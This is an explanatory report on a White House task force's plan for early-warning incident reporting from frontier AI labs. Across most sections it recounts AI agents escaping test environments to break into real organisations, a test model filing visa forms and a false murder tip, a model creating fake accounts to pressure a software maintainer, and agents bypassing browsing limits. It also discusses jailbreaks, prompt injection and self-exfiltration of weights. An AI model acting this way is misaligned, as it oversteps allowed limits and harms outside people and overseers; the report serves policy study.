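# The Super Intelligence Force's plan for early warnings from frontier AI labs

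## What did the Super Intelligence Force say it would do about early warnings?

The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force that advises President Donald Trump's administration on artificial intelligence. At its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026, it put one of its leaders, Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael, in charge of a new reporting system. AI companies would use the system to tell the federal government early when something goes wrong with their models or their security. Seven weeks later, there was still no sign of a finished early-warning protocol.

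On the evening of the meeting, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force had adopted its charter and asked for a study of AI risk. She writes for Semafor, which received the announcement first. A day later, Stan (2026) wrote in The Next Web article *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build the reporting system for labs, and that it should give the government early warnings of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues".

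As far as the public record shows, that phrase describes the full scope, but it is a reporter's wording, and the Force's own may be narrower or broader. Three of the items are familiar security problems. The fourth, "other issues," could cover almost anything, so how much a lab would have to report depends mostly on what Michael decides it means.

### Some terms

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a long task with little supervision. A test environment is a closed-off computer system where a lab lets an agent work so that any mistakes don't affect other systems. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, for example a request for dangerous instructions presented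 as a scene from a novel.

*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person had told it to attack. "Breach" and "hack" usually suggest an outsider breaking into a company, but here the attacker was the lab's own software. It is unclear whether Michael's system would file such an event under "hacks" or "other issues."

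### Where the Force came from and who runs it

The Force came together in less than a week. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on safety. An executive order of the same date told the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes this change as the step before the task force. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a machine that far outperforms people at almost everything. The government's term has no such threshold, so an "SI company" in a White House statement is an AI company. Most reporters still write "AI".

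News of the Super Intelligence Force leaked on Saturday 3 October, when The Wall Street Journal reported that it would have 120 days to set out AI's risks and opportunities. AFP repeated the report in *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), a headline that may reflect how the administration wanted people to see the Force. Trump officially announced the Force on Sunday. He had already met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

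Four officials lead it, and each has another full-time job:

- Jay Clayton, the chair, is Director of National Intelligence, the official who oversees the US intelligence agencies.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law.
- Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency.
- Emil Michael is an under secretary at the Pentagon and leads its work on technology.

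Reports differ on who leads the force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named Clayton and Ferguson as the two heads. A few days later, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) called Ferguson, Kupor and Michael co-chairs. The most recent account, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), lists Clayton as chair and the other three as vice chairs. If that is right, Michael builds the protocol and Clayton presumably has the final say on it.

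According to Ruberry, the wider membership includes the vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, wrote that the Force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Those factions could easily quarrel over a reporting system, because someone has to decide which department hears about a problem first.

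Although its members are senior officials, the Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* when the names were announced. Its members keep the powers of their regular offices, and beyond that the Force can advise, coordinate and apply pressure.

The Force began pressing companies before it had formally met. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites and other systems, the Force's leaders said that companies must report such incidents immediately. The statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full, doesn't include a reporting form, a deadline in hours or an office to contact. Michael's assignment six days later looks like an attempt to supply the missing procedure.

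### What else the Force took on that day

The early-warning protocol was one item among several. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) relayed Clayton's own summary from a television interview the next morning: the meeting had set up protocols, a risk study and various committees. The other pieces, as far as reporters have described them, are these:

- *A report on AI risk.* The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology will write it. Gold gives its three areas as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection, biosecurity and dual-use applications (research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends), and model control and accountability.
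- *A working group on the accord.* Clayton will run it with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Stan.
- *Three subcommittees.* EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) attributes the list to Clayton. One coordinates with the private companies that operate critical infrastructure, one deals with incident reporting and response, and one looks at law enforcement.

The second subcommittee's work is very close to Michael's job. He may do his work through it, or it may handle the government's response to warnings, in which case it would use what he builds. None of the accounts connects the two. The advisers' chapter on "model control and accountability" is also related, since a government that wants labs to keep control of their models will want to know when they lose it. So at least three groups have some claim on the subject, but Michael is the only named person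 with orders to build something.

Stan also relays a Bloomberg report that, according to a White House account, nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules. That is consistent with the group's lack of statutory powers. It also limits the protocol in the near term to an arrangement that labs agree to follow or that officials pressure them to accept, rather than a regulation that went through public notice and comment.

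### When the 120 days run out

The sources point to two possible start dates for the Force's 120-day deadline. AFP mentioned the 120 days on 4 October, before the Force had a charter, and so did Ruberry, who wrote that the Force would complete its report within that time. Counted from the announcement on 4 October, the period ends on 1 February 2027. Gold, however, wrote that adopting the charter started the period, and Stan says the same. Counted from the charter's adoption on 15 October, it ends on 12 February 2027.

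The later date is more likely, because Gold was working from the Force's announcement and a body's deadline would naturally run from the charter that sets it up. The charter would settle the question, but searches up to 6 December 2026 did not find it. The two dates are only eleven days apart. If the later one is right, the Force had used 52 of its 120 days by 6 December.

It is unclear whether the deadline covers the protocol. The deadline is for a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, an opinion piece for The Hill, wrote that the work "reportedly" includes how AI incidents are reported and how Washington should respond to them. If so, the February report might include a recommendation about reporting, though that would still fall short of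 a working system. Michael has no known deadline for his part and could finish it earlier and separately.

### Progress since October

The clearest sign of progress came from a Force meeting on Thursday 12 November. Constantin, citing Reuters, wrote that Michael reported progress on a set of national standards, which would cover how AI developers share cybersecurity information and how they report safety incidents. EconoTimes, citing the same Reuters story, stressed that members had discussed possible approaches but adopted no rule, and that Reuters gave no date for another meeting or a decision. Both accounts rely on the same administration spokesperson, so they do not independently confirm each other.

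In four weeks, the description changed from early warnings about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks in October to national standards for reporting "safety incidents" in November. These were most likely the same project, since the same man was in charge and the subject had hardly changed. But the descriptions differ in timing and scope. A warning is most useful before the damage spreads, while an incident report can be a careful document that arrives weeks afterwards. A national standard also suggests something that many developers would follow, perhaps including smaller ones, whereas the October plan was about labs alerting the government.

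At the November meeting, members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Those organisations would be reporting as victims, whereas Michael's protocol concerns the companies that make the models, which may be victims of a hack or may have built the agent that carried one out.

Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* goes further in its account of the meeting. It says Michael discussed continuing work with AI companies on standardised incident reporting protocols, and that the administration was developing shared standards with the companies that first signed the accord. The piece is mostly about advice to federal agencies on limiting liability for companies that report. Emergent sells software for building apps and also runs a news blog, and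 the post contradicts itself on the date, putting the meeting on 14 November, a Saturday, but also calling it the Thursday meeting. Still, its central point agrees with what the spokesperson told Reuters. In mid-November the protocols were still being developed, with help from the companies that would have to use them.

On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss carrying out the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, describes a White House statement that sets dates for auditors, internal controls and board reviews. It does not mention early warnings. Stan's list of the five dated commitments does not include telling the government about an incident either. The companies must hire auditors by 31 December, but they have no public deadline for reporting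 a breach. Michael attended the meeting, so it is unlikely that nobody in the room knew of the plan. The protocol may not have been ready, or the Force may be keeping it separate from the accord.

### What is still missing

Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no text of the protocol, not even a draft or summary. They also did not find the White House's own account of the 15 October meeting, although Bloomberg's reporters evidently had one. Outsiders therefore know about the plan only from a few sentences in which journalists report what officials said.

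In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and a centre at the National Security Agency released guidance on handling incidents that occur while organisations train and evaluate AI agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes ten key practices, all of them voluntary. The guidance resembles the protocol at a glance, and Michael may well borrow from it, but nothing in the reporting suggests that the Force has adopted it as the procedure for early warnings.

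The Super Intelligence Force also has not said publicly how serious an event must be before a lab has to report it, or how soon the lab would have to do so. There is no reporting form either, so it is unclear whether a warning would be a phone call or a technical file with logs attached.

It is also unknown who would receive the warnings. Michael is building the system, but the warnings may not go to the Pentagon. In *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, an article for the small technology site Paktechstan, Faisal (2026) wrote that the Force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The Reuters story on the same meeting does not mention this, and Faisal does not say that urgent warnings would take that route. When Anthropic had something to report in October, it contacted the State Department on a Thursday and the Force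 the next day.

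## Which incidents made the government want earlier warnings?

The most direct cause was probably a set of fairly small incidents at Anthropic, which the company reported to the Super Intelligence Force six days before Emil Michael got his assignment. No official has publicly linked the report to the assignment, but the Force's leaders, including Michael, complained of "delayed notification" in their response to Anthropic. Over the preceding summer, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had also broken into other organisations' computer systems.

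Two delays matter in each case. The detection delay is how long the lab takes to discover an event, and the notification delay is how long it then takes to tell the government or the affected party. A protocol can set a deadline for notifying them, but a lab can't report an event before discovering it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

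Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but not whose. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), but neither guess was right.

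On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but at first nobody connected this with the news from Hugging Face. The link emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they connected it on the day they shared what they had found.

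OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. A week later it added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. The two companies' announcements were five days apart, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. During those five days, law enforcement had a complaint about an AI attacker that nobody had identified. It is unclear when OpenAI first contacted anyone in government.

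Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, reacted quickly. On 23 July, they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to spot the problem. In late May one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test and decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. Staff took the server offline, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes in its report that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

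On 6 July, before the break-in, OpenAI sent a routine bug report about the flaw that the agents had found to JFrog, which makes the server software. As far as the published timeline shows, nobody outside OpenAI heard that its agents had taken over one of its own servers, which Hugging Face or the government might have wanted to know.

### The break-ins that Anthropic went looking for

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three break-ins in records of 141,006 test runs. They contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the company published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April.

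The harm varied. Claude Opus 4.7 got into one company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's web application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

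Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-ins. They learned of them only because Anthropic had searched its old records, which it did only because OpenAI had gone public in July. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the April incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

On 9 September Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, which the search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

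The September report also corrected the July one. In July, Anthropic had written that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. Six weeks later, it wrote that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at its target, which the July report does not mention. Anthropic attributed the shortcomings of its first analysis to its wish to disclose quickly. Reports sent within days under an early-warning protocol would often be partly wrong for the same reason, so officials would need a way to receive corrections.

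### A test by a British government body

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the next case. In July it set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with live internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes one run in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

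The institute published its first report on 4 August. It is unclear when the institute told Anthropic, the people affected or anyone in Washington. A government, rather than a lab, had found the problem, and the lab was among those who needed to know. Under Michael's plan, as reporters describe it, information goes only from labs to the government, so it isn't clear who would have to report a case like this.

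### More disclosures in September

In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. On 26 September, three days before the White House accord, Axios reported on thousands of AI security incidents. Curi and colleagues link to that article in their account of the Force's demands. The count presumably includes many events far less serious than a break-in, so it isn't comparable to the handful of cases described here, but it suggests how many reports Washington could receive if labs had to report every incident.

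Google has also disclosed intrusions. Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no dated account of them, so the comparison of delays below omits them.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

In May, one of Anthropic's test models submitted an application for a non-immigrant visa through the public form on the State Department's website. In August it submitted 19 more. A department official told Curi and colleagues that the department had processed none of them and that the model had not hacked or compromised any of its systems. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, adds that the applications were incomplete and came after practice environments failed to load.

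A different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the false tip. On 18 July it was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the model's instructions told it not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

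Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers these forms and other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude had also run commands on an outside server by exploiting a basic software flaw, reached data that was meant to require a fee or an access token, and got round the limits on its own browsing tool. Some cases involved federal, state or local government websites. The company attributes the behaviour to persistence, meaning that a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping.

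Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and rated them significantly less severe than the summer's break-ins. It named none of the organisations involved, so the public learned about the visa forms from the State Department. The Force's leaders wrote of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They may have reacted more strongly because government agencies were now among those affected. The difference may also be mostly due to timing, since the Force did not exist in July and could not have made demands of OpenAI then.

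According to the Force, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, close to the signing of the White House accord on 29 September. It is unclear which came first. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on Wednesday 7 October, the State Department on Thursday and the Force on Friday. It published its report the same day.

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports criticism of the company for taking two months to report it. The full delay was 81 days, but if "late September" means the 21st or later, Anthropic did not know about the tip for at least 65 of them, so most of the delay the police objected to came from slow detection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already admitted the underlying weakness, which was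 that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

Anthropic first responded in October by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cut was to last until the company had confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic also said it was changing how it trains its models. On 5 December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) described narrower live web access for models under evaluation, with some web capabilities switched off and more oversight. This wording suggests some access has returned, but the article doesn't date the changes and may be restating October's. None of the changes it lists concerns how fast Anthropic would tell the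 government next time.

### How long each delay was

In the table, "late September" means 21 to 30 September. Where the sources give only a month, the delay appears as a range from the shortest to the longest possible.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | First notice to those affected | First notice to government | Publication | Detection delay | Notification delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
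| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Victim, by 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; from OpenAI, unknown | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 9 days from the first day | Same day to Hugging Face; to government, unknown |
| Three Anthropic break-ins | Earliest in April | Lab, 24 July | 27 July | Unknown | 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days to victims; to government, unknown |
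| Fourth Anthropic break-in | January | Lab, August | By 9 September | Unknown | 9 September | 182–242 days | 39 days at most to victims; to government, unknown |
| UK test of Claude Mythos 5 | July | Outside tester, date unknown | Unknown | UK: its own institute found it; US: unknown | 4 August | Unknown | Unknown |
| First visa application | May | Lab, late September | 8 October | 8 October (State Department); 9 October (the Force) | 9 October | 113–152 days | 8–17 days |
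| Other 19 visa applications | August | Lab, late September | 8 October | 8 October (State Department); 9 October (the Force) | 9 October | 21–60 days | 8–17 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Lab, late September | 7 October | 7 October (police); 9 October (the Force) | 9 October | 65–74 days | 7–16 days |

In every incident where both delays can be calculated, detection took longer than notification. The gap is widest for the older break-ins. For the first visa application, Anthropic took roughly four to five months to notice and at most two and a half weeks to tell the State Department. Even using the shortest estimate for detection and the longest for notification, detection took more than six times as long.

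An instant report in late September would have reached the State Department at most 17 days sooner, and all 20 applications had already been submitted by then. But if Anthropic had found the May application by the end of July, it might have been able to prevent the other 19.

The Hugging Face figures depend on what counts as discovery. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, but its staff had known since 5 July that agents in the same kind of test had taken over an internal server. If a protocol had required a report then, officials could have had a warning six days before the break-in began. They would not have known the target was Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't know either.

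Labs discovered most of the incidents in the table. Hugging Face is the only victim known to have independently recognised an AI attack, and it is a technology company with its own security team and AI-assisted monitoring. Staff at a police tip line or visa office have little reason to suspect that a submitted form came from a lab's test.

Nearly all of the discovery dates come from the labs, and outsiders have few ways to check them. The table also includes only incidents that have been found. Any undiscovered incidents have detection delays that are still growing, so these figures probably make detection look faster than it is.

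## What would labs have to warn the government about?

The White House's official summary of the 15 October meeting, quoted by Reuters, lists the problems that labs would report as breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues". It also uses the phrase "early warnings and systemized notifications". Clayton told CNBC the next morning that Michael also leads the Force's committee on reporting and response, so Michael will probably write the definitions of these problems.

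Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no definition of any of the four categories. The closest thing is the guidance that three federal agencies published on 16 October, but it covers a different set of events.

### Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues"

A breach usually means that an outsider has got into a company's systems or data. For a frontier lab, the worst case is probably the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a full copy can run the model on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards, and the lab can't switch that copy off. But most companies would also call it a breach if someone stole customers' conversations or a few staff passwords, so it's unclear from the word alone which of these incidents the government wants labs to report.

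CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, used a stricter test in 2024. According to SecurityWeek, an exercise it ran with more than 50 AI experts focused on incidents that threaten an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The incident also had to disrupt the system's behaviour and require someone to intervene. The theft of a model's weights might not meet that test if the thief copied them secretly, because the model would keep working as before.

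"Hacks" could mean at least three things. An outsider might break into the lab, which is also a breach. A customer might use the lab's model to break into somebody else's systems. Or the lab's own model might do so without anyone asking, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives two more examples of this last kind, in which an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. It isn't obvious who would have to send the warning in the Gemini case, since one company made the model and another was using it.

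Jailbreaking a model doesn't require breaking into any system. Michael could ask labs to report every successful jailbreak, every new technique that works across many requests, or only the jailbreaks that lead to harm. People try to jailbreak popular models all the time, so reporting every success would produce a constant stream of reports. Reporting new techniques would probably be the most useful, because a technique that works on one company's model may also work on another's.

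"Other issues" has to cover everything else, including some of the events that seem to have prompted the plan. Anthropic's test model submitted visa applications without hacking the State Department or being jailbroken, and the Force's leaders still complained about the late notice. They presumably want to hear about a model's unauthorised actions even when it hasn't broken into anything.

### What the October guidance defines

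The guidance came from CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISSI, the AI testing and standards body within NIST. Its central term is "control incident", which *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. Those limits may define the task or keep humans in charge of it.

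"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The agent is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or some information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking, for instance by moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders or spending money without permission. The incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the lab.

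The limits can be explicit or implicit. The model that sent the false murder tip arguably broke no explicit rule, but its operator surely never meant it to contact the police. If only explicit limits counted, a lab could have fewer incidents to report by giving its agents fewer rules. However, usually only the lab can say what it had implicitly ruled out.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Suppose an agent finds an open route from its test environment to the internet, and engineers close it before the agent uses it. No control incident has occurred, but the lab has learned that its controls had a gap.

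The definition requires "significant" actions, and the agencies write that severity can depend on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. They list severity scores as an area for future work and, for now, advise each organisation to set its own criteria and scoring. Two labs could therefore give the same event very different scores, and officials would struggle to compare their reports.

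The NSA then made the definition slightly less clear. Its press release of 20 October describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026), which is narrower than the guidance in one way. The takeover of OpenAI's own server on 5 July fits the guidance, but a lab could argue that it had no real-world impact. The guidance should carry more weight than a press release about it, but a company looking for a reason not to report something could still quote the NSA.

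### Why a jailbreak is not a control incident

In a footnote, the agencies say they consider actions that an adversary causes to be instructed, so they don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. Their two examples are prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, and intentional backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has built into the model.

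The footnote doesn't mention jailbreaks, but the same reasoning applies to them, since a user who jailbreaks a model is telling it what to do. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, makes the same distinction between a jailbreak, where somebody is trying to make the system misbehave, and a control incident, where nobody told it to. He sees no conflict between the Force's work and the guidance. On his reading, the Force is looking at incidents involving advanced models in general, while the guidance covers one kind in more detail.

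That is probably right, but a company could adopt all ten of the agencies' practices and still have no agreed way of deciding which jailbreaks to report, although the White House has specifically asked to be told about jailbreaks. The same goes for weights stolen by an outsider.

The distinction is also hard to apply quickly. Suppose a user jailbreaks an agent and orders it to break into one company, and the agent then breaks into a second company on its own initiative. Investigators might need weeks to establish that the user ordered only the first break-in. Hugging Face's first guesses about its attacker, for example, were wrong. If labs had to settle the cause before deciding whether to report, many warnings would be late. For an early warning, the Force's rough list may work better than the agencies' careful definition, which is more useful once investigators know what happened.

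NIST takes a broader view of incidents elsewhere. In May it held a workshop on them with more than 400 participants, and on 2 November it announced a report on the results. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. This would cover stolen weights, harmful jailbreaks and agents that exceed their limits. If Michael wants a ready-made scope, this one is closer to the White House's list than the October guidance is.

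### Warnings about what a model can do

These definitions all cover events that happened or nearly happened. A lab may also learn that a model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, such as give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If testers discover this by asking the model to try, it has followed its instructions and stayed within its limits, so there is no incident to report. Yet such a finding could be the most valuable warning, because the government would get it before anyone had misused the model.

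OpenAI made a discovery of this kind in the summer. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI, Bilge (2026) writes that the company announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest rating in its own risk framework, in one of its models. Officials could read that announcement because it was public. If a lab kept such a finding private, it is unclear whether it would have to report it as a breach, a hack or a jailbreak.

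The White House's summary of the plan does not mention capability findings, and neither does the coverage of the Force's November and December meetings. "Other issues" could include them, and "early warnings" might mean more than reports of past events, but both readings are guesses. Gold reported that the Force's risk study will cover biosecurity, but a single study would not give labs a place to report later findings.

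The government may get some of this information through other channels. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The order also created a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government limited access to a model before its release. According to a commentary in Semafor, the White House is asking labs to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release and does not plan to publish the details.

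These arrangements leave two gaps. They focus on cybersecurity, so a biological finding has no obvious place in them. They also depend on a planned release, but a lab may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. One of the models that broke into another organisation's systems during Anthropic's tests was an internal research model.

At the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separated information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event. Capability findings fit more naturally under information sharing, but an open-ended exchange has no fixed deadline, so a lab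 could delay sharing an awkward result until after a product launch.

### Where to set the trigger

Michael also has to choose a trigger, which is the kind and severity of event that labs must report. If he sets the trigger too low, officials will receive more reports than they can read, and an urgent one may wait unread. Sorting reports is already a concern at CISA, which collects reports of ordinary cyberattacks. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes changes meant to cut duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first.

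If he sets the trigger too high, the government will miss the smaller events that come before a serious one. The warning signs that OpenAI had before the Hugging Face break-in caused no reported harm to anyone outside the company, so if the rule had required such harm, OpenAI would not have had to report anything until the break-in.

The Force's leaders have taken the most demanding position so far, since their October demand for immediate reports set no minimum severity. Hoefer says the AI governance think tank GovAI recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. He agrees, arguing that near-misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, not just what failed once in an accident.

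State laws set a much higher threshold for reporting. Fischer and Presta, who write for the Center for European Policy Analysis, call California's definition of a reportable incident narrow and note that New York and Illinois have adopted essentially the same one. They write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it, and that even the European Union's definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack, which caused no deaths, injuries or serious damage to property. A threshold that may exclude the year's best-known AI incident is too high for an early-warning system, even if it suits a law that carries penalties.

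There is a strong case for reporting near-misses, but that doesn't mean officials need to hear about each one the same day. Anthropic's July search found only about one break-in for every 47,000 test runs. If labs urgently reported only events of that kind, officials could read every report. Urgent reports could also cover any agent that takes control of a system it was never given, even inside the lab. That would have included OpenAI's server takeover on 5 July. Labs could send lesser events in regular batches, which analysts could search for patterns. The White House's phrase "early warnings and systemized notifications" may refer to this kind of split, but no official has explained the phrase.

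### Six events under both lists

The table below applies the two lists to three cases that happened or closely resemble real ones, and three that are hypothetical. In the jailbreak, a user discovers a jailbreak and posts it online. In the theft, outsiders copy the weights. In the blocked escape, monitoring software stops an agent before it can leave its test environment. The entries for the Force rely on the most natural reading of four undefined terms, so Michael's protocol could change any of those entries.

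| Event | The Force's list | The October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Visa applications by Anthropic's test model | Probably, under "other issues" | Probably a control incident |
| OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face | Yes, a hack | Yes, a control incident |
| Public jailbreak | Yes, by name | No, because a user instructed the model |
| Weights stolen by outsiders | Yes, a breach | No, but an ordinary cybersecurity incident |
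| Blocked escape attempt | Unclear, perhaps under "other issues" | Yes, at least a near-miss |
| New biological capability found in testing | Unclear, perhaps under "other issues" | No, because nothing went wrong |

Only the Hugging Face intrusion clearly belongs on both lists. The visa applications come close. Hoefer thinks they look a lot like a control incident, since the model left a practice environment and used a live government website. But they had so little effect that they may not count as "significant", so the company would have had a fair argument for leaving them out under the NSA's wording.

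Whether a blocked escape counts as a control incident or a near-miss depends on how far the agent got. If it disabled one safeguard before a second one stopped it, the lab may have had a control incident, even though nothing left the lab. Under the Force's list, a lab could reasonably decide that a failed attempt was not a hack and not report it.

The warning a lab would have to give about stolen weights depends on whether a person or a model took them. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server without instructions, the theft would be a control incident as well as a breach. NIST, NSA and CISA advise labs to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could do this. In the first hours after a theft, a lab might know only that a very large file had left its network, not whether a person or a model had sent it.

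## How would a warning get from a lab to the government?

Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no published procedure for sending the Force an early warning. Anthropic seems to have worked out its own route in October. But any procedure would need roughly the same steps, and federal guidance and outside proposals already describe some of them.

### From the first alert to a closed case

A lab has to detect a problem before it can warn the government. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The tests produce too much data for people to read. If the monitoring systems miss a problem, the first warning has to come from a victim or an outside tester.

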